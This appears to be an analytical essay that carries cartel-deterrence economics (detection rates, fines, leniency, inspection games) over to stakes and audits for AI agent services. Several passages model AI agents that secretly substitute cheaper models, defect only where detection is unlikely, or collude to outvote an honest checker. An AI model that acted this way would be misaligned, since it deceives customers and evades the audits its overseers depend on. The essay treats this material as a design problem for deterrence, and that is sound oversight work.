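Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated the chance of detection from how long known cartels had lasted. If authorities have the same chance of catching a cartel every year, the average duration in years is one divided by that chance, so shorter durations suggest more frequent detection. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, applied the same approach to Europe.

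Ormosi (2014), in *A Tip of the Iceberg?*, instead used capture-recapture, treating firms that the Commission caught more than once as the recaptures. In the 2011 working version, Ormosi counted 94 repeat offenders among 492 firms.

| Study | Data | Estimated detection rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Eckard | 184 US federal cases, 1961–1988 | At most 13–17% |
| Combe and colleagues | 86 EU convictions, 1969–2007 | 12.9–13.3% |
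| Ormosi | 110 EU cases, 1985–2005 | Below 20% in all but three years, often below 10% |

Ormosi's estimates are for individual firms rather than whole cartels, and cover only firms that the Commission caught at least once. Firms it never caught were presumably no easier to catch, so Ormosi treats the estimates as upper bounds.

*What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* (Harrington and Wei, 2017) explains a less obvious problem with the studies of duration. A cartel can end because an authority discovers it or because its members fall out, and its duration reflects both risks. The familiar figure of about 15 per cent a year is therefore the chance that a cartel ends for any reason. It equals the chance of discovery only if cartels never collapse on their own.

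Suppose that 15 per cent of cartels end each year, through either discovery or collapse, and that discovery is as likely in the year of a collapse as in any other. If none collapse, the yearly discovery rate is 15 per cent and authorities eventually catch them all. If 10 per cent collapse each year, the discovery rate is 5.6 per cent and authorities catch 37 per cent. If 14 per cent collapse, the discovery rate is 1.2 per cent and authorities catch 8 per cent. The durations of the discovered cartels look the same in all three cases, so they provide no information about how many cartels escape. Harrington and Wei list several studies that treated 15 per cent as the chance of being caught, including one by Harrington.

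They also asked whether discovered cartels last longer or shorter than cartels in general. Cartels that are easy to discover have shorter lives and are overrepresented in the records, which makes the measured average duration too low, but cartels that collapse easily often disappear before anyone notices them, which makes the average too high. In most of their simulations, the net error was below 20 per cent. After correcting for it, they estimated that an average cartel has a 17 per cent chance of ending each year.

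### From a yearly rate to a lifetime rate

The chance that a cartel is discovered rises with each year it operates, just as the chance of detection rises with each additional independent observer. If an authority has a 15 per cent chance each year of catching a cartel that would otherwise continue, its chance of catching the cartel is 56 per cent over five years and 80 per cent over ten. It is therefore a mistake to use the yearly rate to say that authorities catch "15 per cent of cartels", which would be a lifetime rate.

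The lifetime detection rate is lower when cartels can also collapse. Under the same assumption about discovery in the year of a collapse, the lifetime rate equals the yearly discovery rate divided by the yearly rate at which cartels end. With Harrington and Wei's figure of 17 per cent for the rate at which cartels end, a lifetime detection rate of 25 to 30 per cent corresponds to a yearly discovery rate of 4 to 5 per cent.

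### Overcharges and the limits on fines

The overcharge is the percentage by which a cartel raises prices above the competitive level. Connor and Lande (2019), in *Does Crime Pay?*, report a median of 23 per cent across 1,705 estimates, some of which cover cartels from as early as the eighteenth century. The mean is 49 per cent, because a few cartels raised prices far more than the rest. For cartels that ended between 2000 and 2018, the median is 20 per cent.

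Other economists think these estimates are too high. *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* (Allain, Boyer and colleagues, 2013) cites an analysis by Boyer and Kotchoni that corrected a similar database for estimation errors and for journals' preference for striking results, and found a median overcharge of about 14 per cent. *On the plausibility of small cartel overcharges* (Padilla, Andreu and colleagues, 2024) describes another review that removed the least credible estimates and arrived at 18 per cent. In that review, 23 per cent of cartels had overcharges below 10 per cent and 7 per cent had none. Padilla and colleagues work for a consultancy and appear as expert witnesses in cartel cases, where defendants benefit from low estimates.

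American sentencing guidelines start from a fine of 20 per cent of the sales the cartel affected. The EU limits each firm's fine to 10 per cent of its total annual turnover, including sales of products unrelated to the cartel. Allain and colleagues report that this cap applied in four of the 13 largest recent cases. In a cartel of hydrogen peroxide producers, it reduced Solexis's fine from €31 million to €25.6 million.

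The cap can prevent deterrence, just as an offender's limited wealth can. In an example from Allain and colleagues, a cartel raises a firm's yearly profit by 7 per cent of its sales in the affected market. If the yearly probability of detection is 15 per cent, the fine must be 46.7 per cent of those sales to deter the firm. A firm with no other sales would pay at most 10 per cent of them. The cap allows a large enough fine only if the cartelised product makes up less than about a fifth of the firm's turnover.

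### Do cartels pay?

Connor and Lande conclude that penalties on cartels are usually too small to deter them. They studied 75 cartels in the United States and calculated the penalty needed for deterrence by dividing the overcharge by the probability of detection and conviction, which they put at 25 to 30 per cent over a cartel's lifetime. They counted fines and private settlements as penalties, and treated each year that an executive spent in prison as equivalent to a $6 million penalty. On average, the penalties came to between 9 and 21 per cent of the amount needed, and only two cartels received penalties near or above it. Connor and Lande therefore recommend making penalties five times as large.

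They multiply the harm to customers rather than the gain to the firms, but they consider the two nearly equal for cartels. A more serious limitation is that the sample is old, consisting mostly of cartels convicted between 1990 and 2005.

In *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe* (2011), Monnier and Combe reached a similar conclusion about 64 EU decisions from 1975 to 2009. According to Allain and colleagues, only one of the 64 fines met their standard for deterrence.

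Allain and colleagues examined fines on 121 firms from 2005 to 2010 and found that many were large enough to deter collusion. They reasoned that a cartel's members decide each year whether to continue, which would bring another year's extra profit and another year's risk of a fine. If the yearly extra profit is *g* and the yearly probability of detection is *p*, a fine deters them if it exceeds *g*/*p*. At a yearly detection probability of 15 per cent, the fine must exceed 6.67 times the yearly extra profit, however long the cartel lasts.

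The cartel's planned duration does not affect the calculation because discovery ends the cartel. If the members plan to stop after fewer years, their expected profit and their chance of paying the fine fall in the same proportion.

Allain and colleagues found that 54 of the 121 fines were large enough to deter, assuming a 23 per cent overcharge. With a 13 per cent overcharge, between 52 and 79 per cent of the fines were large enough under most of their assumptions about costs and demand. They wrote in their 2013 paper that a majority of fines deterred, but in the published version they wrote more cautiously that "a significant number" did.

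Caution is warranted because the Commission published exact sales for only 40 of the firms and gave ranges for the others. In one calculation with a 13 per cent overcharge, 58 per cent of all the fines were sufficient, but only 15 per cent of the fines on the 40 firms with exact figures were. Allain and colleagues also generally used the fines before reductions for cooperation, so many firms paid less than the amounts in the calculations. But they left out private damages, which add to the penalty.

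### One cartel calculated both ways

Suppose a firm sells €100 million a year of a cartelised product for six years. Connor and Lande would apply a 23 per cent overcharge to all €600 million, which gives €138 million. Allain and colleagues would count one year's extra profit. With a 13 per cent overcharge and no loss of customers, that is 13/113 of yearly sales, or €11.5 million.

| Calculation | Gain or harm counted | Detection probability | Fine needed |
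|---|---|---|---|
| Connor and Lande | €138 million over six years | 25% over the cartel's life | €552 million |
| With the lower overcharge | €69 million over six years | 25% over the cartel's life | €276 million |
| With 15% yearly detection | €69 million over six years | 62% over six years | €111 million |
| Allain and colleagues | €11.5 million in one year | 15% a year | €77 million |

The lower overcharge halves the fine. The next step raises the lifetime detection rate from 25 to 62 per cent, which divides the fine by 2.5. The last step accounts for discovery stopping a cartel before it has collected all six years of profit, and reduces the fine by less than a third.

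Monnier and Combe's standard, as Allain and colleagues describe it, divides the profit from all six years by the probability of detection in a single year, as if the firm earned six years' profit but risked detection in only one of them. Even with the lower overcharge, this gives €460 million, six times the €77 million in the last row. This mismatch explains much of the gap between finding one fine in 64 sufficient and finding roughly half sufficient.

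Connor and Lande's formula does not have this flaw, and it agrees closely with the yearly one if both use the same detection rate. When 17 per cent of cartels end each year, a lifetime rate of 25 per cent corresponds to a yearly rate of 4.25 per cent. Dividing €11.5 million by that gives €271 million, compared with €276 million in the table. Apart from the overcharge, the disagreement is therefore mainly about how many cartels are never discovered, which cannot be estimated from the data on duration.

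Neither side has a firm estimate of the detection rate. Connor and Lande chose 25 to 30 per cent from the upper part of a range in earlier studies. A yearly discovery rate of 15 per cent, combined with Harrington and Wei's 17 per cent, would mean that authorities eventually catch almost nine cartels in ten. That is hard to reconcile with simulations by Davies and Ormosi, who estimate that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones. Allain and colleagues have the better formula, but they probably use too high a detection rate in it. In one of their calculations, reducing the rate from 15 to 10 per cent lowered the share of fines that were sufficient from 44 to 33 per cent.

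The same formula gives a rough test of the fragrance fine. At a detection rate of 15 per cent, a fine of €471.9 million would deter the three companies if they expected a combined gain of less than €71 million a year. At 4.25 per cent, the limit would be about €20 million.

### What cartels' behaviour shows about deterrence

All 121 firms in Allain and colleagues' sample joined a cartel, including those whose fines were in theory large enough to deter them. Those firms may have expected smaller fines, so their joining does not refute the rule. Many of the cartels began before the Commission's total cartel fines rose from €293 million in 1995–1999 to €9.4 billion in 2005–2009. The sample also excludes every firm that the prospect of a fine deterred.

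In *Does enforcement deter cartels?*, Bos, Davies and colleagues looked for those missing cartels by comparing illegal cartels with historical legal ones. Very small and very large overcharges were less common among the illegal cartels. This fits the theory if the risk of punishment discourages cartels with little to gain and makes others avoid conspicuous price rises. Bos and colleagues call the evidence tentative, since legal and illegal cartels may differ in other ways. The evidence suggests that enforcement affects behaviour, but not that the effect follows *g*/*p*.

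### Leniency for the first member to confess

Authorities can raise the detection probability by giving cartel members a reason to report each other. Under a leniency programme, the first firm to confess can escape its fine, and others that cooperate may receive reductions. Each member then has to worry that a partner will confess first. The United States introduced the modern version in 1993, and the EU followed in 1996.

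In Allain and colleagues' model, a leniency programme lets a firm undercut its partners and report the cartel at the same time. This option reduces the fine needed for deterrence from *g*/*p* to *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *g* is the yearly profit and *p* is the probability of detection. At a detection probability of 15 per cent, the fine falls from 6.67 to 5.67 times the yearly profit, even if the programme does not make detection more likely.

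Leniency also lowers the average fine. If one of three equal members escapes its fine, the average falls by a third, so the detection probability has to rise by half to keep the expected penalty the same. A programme that is too generous could make joining a cartel more attractive.

Leniency programmes produce many cases. *Triggering Inspections* (2008) reports that leniency applications led to roughly two thirds of a then-recent group of formal EU charges. Padilla and colleagues found that more than half of EU fines since 1998 included a leniency reduction. Salvador (2026) reports in *EU fines fragrance suppliers €471.9 million over exchanges of pricing information* that all three companies in the fragrance case cooperated under the leniency programme.

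These figures do not show how much leniency raises *p*. Some firms confess only after an investigation has begun, and the authorities might have caught some of the others anyway. Harrington and Wei also point out that a firm has less to lose by confessing once its cartel has collapsed, so some applications may expose cartels that were already over.

Evidence on the effect of leniency programmes is mixed. Ormosi's estimated detection rate peaked in 1993 and 1998, close to the introduction of the American and European programmes, but did not rise after the EU reformed its programme in 2002. The European Commission set up a specialised cartel unit in 1998, which could explain part of that year's peak. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found that the stronger leniency policy had no significant effect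 on when cartels broke up.

Connor and Lande would also pay rewards to individuals who report cartels, and perhaps to companies. A service for AI agents could similarly let the first colluding agent to confess keep its stake and collect part of the others' stakes. In AgentCity, where two colluding checkers can outvote an honest one, this might expose collusion that voting would miss. It would not help if the same operator controlled both colluders.

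### Matching the period of the gain to the period of detection

A service that sets stakes can easily make the mistake that Allain and colleagues found in Monnier and Combe's calculation. Suppose a provider gains $100 a day by using a cheaper model, and tests with planted violations show that a provider doing this continuously has a 30 per cent chance of losing its stake within 30 days. If the risk is constant, it is about 1.2 per cent a day.

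If the first detection stops the cheating, the stake has to exceed the daily gain divided by the daily probability of detection, or about $8,500. If the service acts on its findings only at the end of the month, the provider collects the full $3,000 whatever the auditors find, so the stake has to exceed $3,000 divided by 0.3, or $10,000.

Mixing the periods produces very different figures. Dividing the daily gain by the monthly probability gives collateral of $333, so a provider would risk an expected loss of $100 a month to gain $3,000. Dividing the monthly gain by the daily probability gives about $254,000, and many honest providers could not afford to lock up that much.

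A service also cannot safely estimate *p* from how long its expelled providers had been cheating. If they had cheated for 50 days on average, it might infer a daily detection rate of 2 per cent and set the stake at $5,000. But other providers may have stopped cheating or left the market before anyone noticed. In that case, as with cartels, 2 per cent is the rate at which cheating ends for any reason. The detection rate is lower, so a $5,000 stake is too small.

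## Sizing the stake when the detection probability is uncertain

Every method of estimating the detection probability *p* leaves a range of possible values, but a service has to ask for a single stake. How cautious the service must be depends on what the agent knows. If the agent is as uncertain as the service, it can act only on the average chance of losing its stake, but if it knows its own chance, it can defect when that chance is low and behave honestly otherwise.

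Suppose a service plants 38 violations and one of them ends in forfeiture. If the service treated every value of *p* as equally likely before the test, its belief afterwards is a Beta distribution, which statisticians often use to describe uncertainty about a probability. Its parameters are 2 and 38, one more than the number of violations that ended in forfeiture and one more than the number that did not. The average value of *p* is 2/40, or 5 per cent, but there is an 18 per cent chance that *p* is below 2 per cent and a 9 per cent chance that it is above 10 per cent.

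### An agent that is equally uncertain

If a risk-neutral agent shares this belief and considers a single defection, only the average of *p* matters, because the agent's expected loss is *S* times that average. The stake therefore has to exceed *g*/0.05, or 20 times the gain, just as it would if everyone knew that *p* was 5 per cent.

An agent that can defect repeatedly is harder to deter, because each unpunished defection is evidence that *p* is low. After ten unpunished defections in a row, its mean estimate of *p* falls from 5 to 4 per cent, so a stake of 20*g* gives an expected penalty of only 0.8*g*.

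If the agent defects on every job until it loses its stake, it collects 1/*p* gains on average. Since it does not know *p*, it has to average 1/*p* over all the values that *p* might take. For a Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, that average is

(*a* + *b* − 1)/(*a* − 1),

which is 39 here. A stake of 30*g* would therefore deter a single defection but not an open-ended series of them. For an agent with 100 jobs ahead of it, the minimum is about 31*g*. These figures assume that the agent keeps its gains and learns the result of each audit before the next job.

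### Why the average multiplier is so high

When *p* is uncertain, the average of 1/*p* is higher than 1 divided by the average of *p*. If *p* is equally likely to be 1 or 9 per cent, its average is 5 per cent, which gives a multiplier of 20. But the multipliers for 1 and 9 per cent are 100 and about 11, which average about 56. Lowering *p* from 5 to 1 per cent adds 80 to the multiplier, while raising it from 5 to 9 per cent subtracts only about 9.

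For some beliefs, the average multiplier is infinite. If *f*(*p*) is the density of the belief, the average multiplier is the integral of *f*(*p*)/*p*, which is infinite when the density does not shrink towards zero as *p* does. An example is the belief that *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 per cent, which again gives an average *p* of 5 per cent. If the service rules out values below 0.1 per cent, the average multiplier is about 46. If it rules out only values below 0.01 per cent, the average multiplier is about 69, and every further tenfold reduction in the cut-off adds another 23.

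The same thing happens when a service with no prior idea of *p* plants 60 violations and none ends in forfeiture. The average of *p* is then 1/62, but the average of 1/*p* is infinite because of tiny values of *p*, about which the test provides almost no evidence. The average of 1/*p* is therefore no use for setting a stake.

### An agent that knows its own odds

An agent may know much more about *p* than the service does. A provider might notice that nobody re-runs a certain kind of request, or find that a test cannot tell its cheap model from the advertised one, as happened with an older release in the *API-TAIL* experiment. An agent with this knowledge defects whenever its own *p* is below *g*/*S*.

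Suppose *p* varies between jobs according to the Beta distribution above, and the agent knows *p* for each job. With a stake of 20*g*, it defects on the 59 per cent of jobs where *p* is below 5 per cent. Only 2.8 per cent of these defections end in forfeiture, because the agent avoids the jobs where detection is likely. On average it makes an extra 0.26*g* per job, including the jobs it does honestly. If violations were planted evenly across all jobs, the measured detection rate would still be 5 per cent.

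Deterring this agent on all but the 5 per cent of jobs that are riskiest for the service requires a stake of 109*g*, which is enough to deter it when *p* is about 0.9 per cent. Deterring it on all but the riskiest 1 per cent requires 260*g*.

The same percentages apply if *p* is identical for every agent and only the service is uncertain about it, but a stake of 20*g* then has a 59 per cent chance of leaving defection profitable for every agent and a 41 per cent chance of making it unprofitable for all of them. More testing can settle which is true, whereas if *p* varies between jobs, more testing only shows more precisely how much it varies.

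### People who misjudge their chances

Agents can also be wrong about *p*. In *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals Are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension*, Bebchuk and Kaplow (1992) doubted that most people would know the chance of a ticket if it were 2.74 per cent for double-parking and 0.89 per cent for speeding. They assumed that people's estimates are right on average, with some too high and others too low.

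In their example, the authorities want an expected penalty of 10. They can impose a penalty of 500 with a probability of 2 per cent, or a penalty of 100 with a probability of 10 per cent. Half of the population overestimates the probability by one percentage point, and the other half underestimates it by the same amount.

| Penalty | True probability | Expected penalty if overestimated | Expected penalty if underestimated |
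|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 15 | 5 |
| 100 | 10% | 11 | 9 |

The large penalty with rare checks deters some people too much and others too little. The smaller penalty brings both groups close to the intended 10. If more frequent checks do not cost too much, the best penalty can therefore be below the maximum, even for risk-neutral offenders.

The result holds only if the relative error (the error divided by the true probability) falls as the probability rises. In the example, the second policy would produce less variation even if people misjudged the 10 per cent probability by up to five percentage points. Bebchuk and Kaplow thought the condition plausible and called for research on it. The condition holds for anyone who estimates *p* without bias from a fixed number of past cases. With 400 cases, the typical error is about 35 per cent of the true value when *p* is 2 per cent and 15 per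 cent when *p* is 10 per cent.

Polinsky and Shavell show that the argument depends on people having different estimates of the probability of detection. If everyone misjudges it in the same way, the maximum fine is still best when offenders are risk-neutral, because the authorities can adjust the probability to allow for the shared mistake. Polinsky and Shavell also point out that extra checks may be wasted if people cannot distinguish very small probabilities. If people treat every chance below 1 per cent as 1 per cent, raising the true figure from 0.5 to 1 per cent deters no additional people.

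A bond that deters defection more than necessary does no harm, so only agents that underestimate *p* matter when setting its size. Underestimating *p* by one percentage point doubles the stake needed when the true value is 2 per cent, but raises it by only 11 per cent when the true value is 10 per cent.

### Agents that are harder to catch

Bebchuk and Kaplow's *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals* (1993) deals with people who actually differ in how easily the authorities can catch them. Becker's argument for the maximum penalty is guaranteed to hold only if the authorities know how elusive each person is before spending anything on an investigation. If they find out only after catching someone, or never find out, a lower penalty may be better. Friehe (2008), in *Optimal sanctions and endogeneity of differences in detection probabilities*, summarises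 the recommendation as a penalty that increases with a person's ability to avoid detection.

The size of the bond agents must post depends on when the service learns about these differences. Suppose that half of the agents have a *p* of 1 per cent and half have a *p* of 9 per cent, and each could gain $1,000 by defecting. If the service can tell them apart in advance, it can ask for $100,000 from the first group and about $11,100 from the second, an average of roughly $55,600. If it cannot, everyone has to post $100,000. Learning the difference after an audit would let the service take less from agents in the second group, but they would already have locked up the larger amount.

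Setting separate stakes works only if agents cannot manipulate how they are classified, because an agent that is harder to detect can post almost $89,000 less collateral by passing as one that is easier to detect. The service may be able to classify agents by job type or advertised model size, since it can see these directly.

Friehe models people whose choice of how much education to get changes their chance of detection. If they overlook some of the benefits of education, it may be best to impose lower penalties, rather than higher ones, on people who are harder to catch. A service could face a similar problem if encrypting customers' data made a provider harder to audit. Requiring a larger stake from these providers would discourage encryption, which benefits customers.

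### Ambiguity aversion

So far, the uncertain agents have treated an unknown probability like a known one with the same average, but many people do not. In the standard experiment, named after Daniel Ellsberg, most people would rather bet on known odds than unknown odds. Economists call known odds "risk" and unknown odds "ambiguity", so they call this preference ambiguity aversion. If offenders felt the same way about audits, uncertainty about *p* would strengthen deterrence and allow a smaller stake.

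Snow and Warren (2005), in *Ambiguity About Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare*, modeled how uncertainty about the audit probability affects how much income a taxpayer hides. Under expected utility theory, more uncertainty around the same average probability makes no difference, even to someone who dislikes risk, so they added a function that converts each possible audit probability into the weight the taxpayer gives it. If the function curves upward, uncertainty raises the perceived chance of an audit above the true one, and the taxpayer hides less. If it curves downward, the taxpayer likes ambiguity and hides more.

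In a simple version they cite, the perceived probability differs from the true one by a multiple of the standard deviation of the person's belief. For the Beta belief above, the standard deviation is 3.4 percentage points. An agent that adds half of that to the average of its belief acts as if *p* were 6.7 per cent, which reduces the multiplier from 20 to about 15. An agent that subtracts the same amount acts as if *p* were 3.3 per cent, which raises the multiplier to about 30. A single stake large enough to deter both agents would have to be 50 per cent higher than without ambiguity.

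Experimental results conflict on which reaction is more common. Snow and Warren describe two experiments in which the true chance of a loss was 0.1 per cent. About three quarters of the subjects were ambiguity-averse in one and nearly two thirds in the other, while 5 and 9 per cent, respectively, liked ambiguity. However, studies that fit a single model of a typical person to everyone's choices suggest that people like ambiguity when a loss is unlikely. Snow and Warren concluded that making audits less predictable might not improve compliance, since tax authorities cannot tell the two kinds of taxpayer apart.

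Calford and DeAngelo, in *Ambiguity and enforcement*, tested reactions to hidden monitoring with 182 students. One player divided a known amount of monitoring between two roads. The other player could speed on either road or choose a safe option, and saw the division in only some rounds. Speeding was as good as the safe option when the chance of being monitored on the chosen road was 40 per cent.

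In the version that isolates ambiguity, their fitted model implies the following rates of choosing the safe option:

| Expected monitoring | Division shown | Division hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 22% |
| 50% | 80% | 48% |

Hiding the division deterred some drivers when speeding was profitable on average, but encouraged speeding when it was unprofitable. A stake above *g* divided by the average *p* makes defection unprofitable on average, which is the situation where uncertainty weakened deterrence. The students may have been cautious about possible gains and bolder about possible losses, or some may have disliked ambiguity while others liked it. The experiment could not separate these explanations. Its monitoring rates were also far higher than the few per cent at which bonds become very large.

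A tax-themed experiment by Salmon and Shniderman (2019), in *Ambiguity in criminal punishment*, found at best weak evidence of ambiguity aversion. Subjects responded to changes in a known probability of punishment much as standard theory predicts, but hardly responded when the probability was ambiguous.

People may also dislike unknown odds because they distrust whoever knows them. In Chen's *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet once nobody else had better information about it. An agent would still have reason to distrust a service that knows its own audit rate, but might not if the service doesn't know the rate either. Overall, the evidence is too mixed to justify reducing a stake because *p* is uncertain, and all of it comes from human subjects.

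### Comparing the rules

A service can base the stake on an average, a quantile or the worst case. Under a quantile rule, the service leaves a chosen share of cases uncovered, such as the 5 per cent with the lowest *p*, and sets the stake high enough to deter defection in the rest. Under a worst-case rule, it sets the stake for the lowest possible *p*. The next table applies these rules to the Beta belief and a gain of $1,000, with capital costing 8 per cent a year and each job locking up the stake for a week. The last column shows how often defection would still pay an agent that knew its own *p*.

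| Basis for the stake | Stake | Capital cost per job | Defection pays in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average *p* | $20,000 | $31 | 59% of cases |
| Average of 1/*p* | $39,000 | $60 | 26% |
| All but the lowest 10% | $73,000 | $112 | 10% |
| All but the lowest 5% | $109,000 | $167 | 5% |
| All but the lowest 1% | $260,000 | $399 | 1% |
| Worst case, if *p* is at least 0.5% | $200,000 | $307 | None |

The Beta distribution allows detection probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, so the worst-case stake is infinite unless the service can guarantee a minimum above zero. It could do this by re-running one job in 200, chosen at random after the provider has delivered the work, provided that every false result among the re-run jobs led to forfeiture.

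The best quantile depends on how much harm a defection does. If each defection costs a customer $1,000, a stake based on the average *p* leaves an expected harm of $587 per job, or a total of $618 with the capital cost. The total is $212 when the stake covers all but the lowest 10 per cent of values of *p*, $217 when it covers all but the lowest 5 per cent, and $409 when it covers all but the lowest 1 per cent. If each defection costs the customer $10,000, these last three totals become $1,112, $667 and $499, so the largest of the three stakes has the lowest total cost.

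An honest agent that earns $200 on a week's job would lose money if the stake were above about $130,000, which rules out the stakes in the last two rows.

Quantile rules are sensitive to assumptions about rare cases. A uniform belief over *p* from 0 to 10 per cent has the same average as the Beta belief, but covering all but the lowest 5 per cent of the distribution takes a stake of $200,000 instead of $109,000. A test with 38 planted violations cannot reliably show which belief is closer to the truth.

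### Buying information instead of collateral

If all agents have the same *p* and the service is unsure what it is, more tests can reduce the stake. Suppose the service sets the stake high enough for all but the lowest 5 per cent of its probability distribution for *p*. If it plants another 40 violations and two end in forfeiture, its average estimate of *p* stays at 5 per cent, but the required stake falls from 109 to 57 times the gain. With a gain of $1,000, this saves $79 in capital costs on each week-long job. If each planted violation costs $50, the 40 tests cost $2,000, which the savings cover after about 25 jobs.

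Later tests save less. If the marketplace planted another 360 violations and 18 ended in forfeiture, the stake would fall to 29 times the gain, saving another $43 per job. These tests would cost $18,000, which would take about 420 jobs to recover. A marketplace that handles thousands of such jobs should run them, but one that handles a few dozen would do better to ask for the larger stake. If jobs locked up the stake for only a day, the savings per job would be a seventh as large, and recovering the cost would take seven times as many jobs.

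Testing can also show that the existing stake is probably inadequate. If none of the first 40 extra violations, which would cost $2,000 in total, ended in forfeiture, the service's mean estimate would fall to 2.5 per cent and the required stake would double to about 221 times the gain.

When *p* varies between jobs, the service gains more by raising the lowest values. Suppose it adds a full re-run of a random 1 per cent of all jobs, at $50 each, and agents forfeit their stake whenever a re-run finds a false result. These audits cost an average of 50 cents per job and raise a *p* of 0.9 per cent to about 1.9 per cent. The stake needed to cover all but the lowest 5 per cent of cases then falls from 109 to 52 times the gain, which saves about $87 of capital per job. The same audits would save only about $5 if the service based its stake on the average *p*.

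## Whether to announce, randomise or hide audit rates

The stake needed to deter an agent depends partly on what the agent knows about audits, and a service controls some of that knowledge. It has to decide separately how often to audit, whether to reveal that rate, and whether to reveal which jobs it will audit. For example, a service can promise to audit one job in a hundred and pick the jobs at random, so that agents know the rate but not which jobs will be audited. Police who announce where they will put their speed cameras are telling drivers which places will be checked.

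### The inspection game

The deterrence condition assumes the service sets an audit rate and keeps to it. In some designs, however, auditors decide whether a check is worth the cost. At EigenAI, for example, anyone can challenge a result, but nobody has to. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

Suppose an agent with a $300 stake can gain $3 by defecting, which it keeps even if caught. An audit costs the auditor 50 cents and always exposes a defection, for which the auditor receives a $10 bounty. Compared with honest work and no audit, the two sides make the following amounts:

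| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent defects | Agent −$297, auditor +$9.50 | Agent +$3, auditor $0 |
| Agent is honest | Agent $0, auditor −$0.50 | Agent $0, auditor $0 |

If auditors never check, agents defect, which makes checking profitable. If auditors always check, agents stop defecting and every audit loses 50 cents, so auditors stop checking. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side is indifferent between its two options. Agents are indifferent when the audit rate times $300 equals $3, so auditors check 1 per cent of jobs. Auditors are indifferent when the defection rate times $10 equals 50 cents, so agents defect on 5 per cent of jobs.

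| Change | Audit rate | Defection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% |
| Stake rises to $600 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Bounty rises to $20 | 1% | 2.5% |
| Audit cost falls to 25 cents | 1% | 2.5% |

Doubling the stake leaves the defection rate unchanged because auditors respond by checking less. At the old audit rate, the expected penalty would be $6 and every agent would be honest. Auditors would then find nothing and cut back until the audit rate reached 0.5 per cent and the expected penalty was back at $3. They still need to find a defection in 5 per cent of their audits to cover their costs, whatever the stake.

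If the bounty is instead a share of the forfeited money, as it is for EigenAI's challengers, doubling the stake also doubles the bounty, and the defection rate falls to 2.5 per cent. Charging auditors for mistaken challenges raises the defection rate. If auditors also lost $2 whenever they challenged an honest job, the rate would have to reach about 21 per cent before auditing paid.

### Auditors that learn

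*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this game to the training of language models. A solver model answers a question, and an auditor model decides whether to challenge the answer. Both learn from rewards and penalties. Heavier penalties make the solver more careful, but an auditor that trains alongside a careful solver learns that challenges are rarely rewarded. Agarwal and colleagues derive the mixed equilibrium and point out that it is generally unstable, so two models that adjust gradually may never settle there.

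Their remedy is to keep changing the rewards. A controller picks one of eight tables of rewards and penalties, trains both models on it for a while, measures the results on fresh problems, and gradually picks the tables that work best more often. In the experiments, both models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The solver wrote a program or declined to, and the auditor could write one test that it predicted the program would fail.

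Over 80 rounds of training, the share of all responses that were wrong programs fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent. It stayed near 60 per cent under two fixed reward tables and when the solver trained alone. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, another benchmark, the rate was 56.75 per cent with the controller and 84 per cent with one of the fixed tables.

The solver trained with the controller achieved some of that improvement by declining more often, and it solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems overall than the one trained on that fixed table. Agarwal and colleagues ran each version only once. The controller also switched between whole tables, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from keeping the auditor active. The penalties were also training signals, which change a model's behaviour directly, whereas a forfeited stake costs the operator money.

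### Committing to a rate

A service can avoid the inspection game by committing to an audit rate. In the example, if it commits to auditing 1.1 per cent of jobs, the expected penalty is $3.30, so a risk-neutral agent never defects. The audits cost about half a cent per job. Becker's case for large penalties and rare checks assumes such a commitment.

When a commitment to audit keeps every agent honest, the audits find nothing, and the service could save money by quietly skipping them. Agents who expect this will start to defect. A program that nobody can switch off keeps the service from skipping audits, as in Shelby, where the blockchain selects the reports to inspect.

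Another approach is to plant violations for auditors to find. If the service planted them in 1 per cent of jobs and paid $50 for each one exposed, auditors would break even on 50-cent audits without any real cheating. Auditors who are paid only for catching real cheating have little reason to stay in business once it becomes rare. *Both Eyes Open* uses evolutionary game theory to model this problem in a market for auditing AI companies. In the model, if companies learn to tailor their behaviour to the quality of the audits, rewards that depend mainly on catching unsafe behaviour discourage auditors from developing better methods.

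*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) works out which audit rates to commit to when agents can make different false claims. In the model, an authority announces an audit probability for each possible claim, and agents then choose the profitable response that hurts the authority most. Every agent compares its honest payment with the most it could expect from lying. Agents whose honest payment is above some threshold therefore tell the truth, and those below it all make the false claim with the highest expected payment.

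Suppose a marketplace pays $10, $20 or $50 for a batch of work, depending on which of three models the provider reports using. A provider caught in a false report pays a penalty of twice the amount it claimed. To keep a provider using the $10 model honest, the marketplace must audit more than 25 per cent of $20 claims and more than 40 per cent of $50 claims. It does not need to audit $10 claims, because nobody gains by making one falsely. If the three claims are equally common, these rates average about 22 per cent, whereas a single rate for all claims would have to exceed 40 per cent.

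The best policy may tolerate some lying. If very few providers use the cheapest model, the marketplace could let them lie. It would then need to audit just over 30 per cent of $50 claims to keep the $20 providers honest. It can also steer the liars towards the less harmful of the two false claims by auditing that claim slightly less than the other.

Das and colleagues prove that when an authority commits to its audit rates in advance, a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never makes the authority worse off. They also consider an authority that sees all the reports before choosing its rates. Under their assumptions, including that no single report noticeably changes the totals, waiting brings no advantage. A service that meets these assumptions can therefore publish its rates in advance without losing anything.

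### Concentrating audits and announcing them

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that when a service has too few auditors to deter everyone, it can be best to choose an arbitrary group, announce that the group will face intensive checks, and leave everyone else alone.

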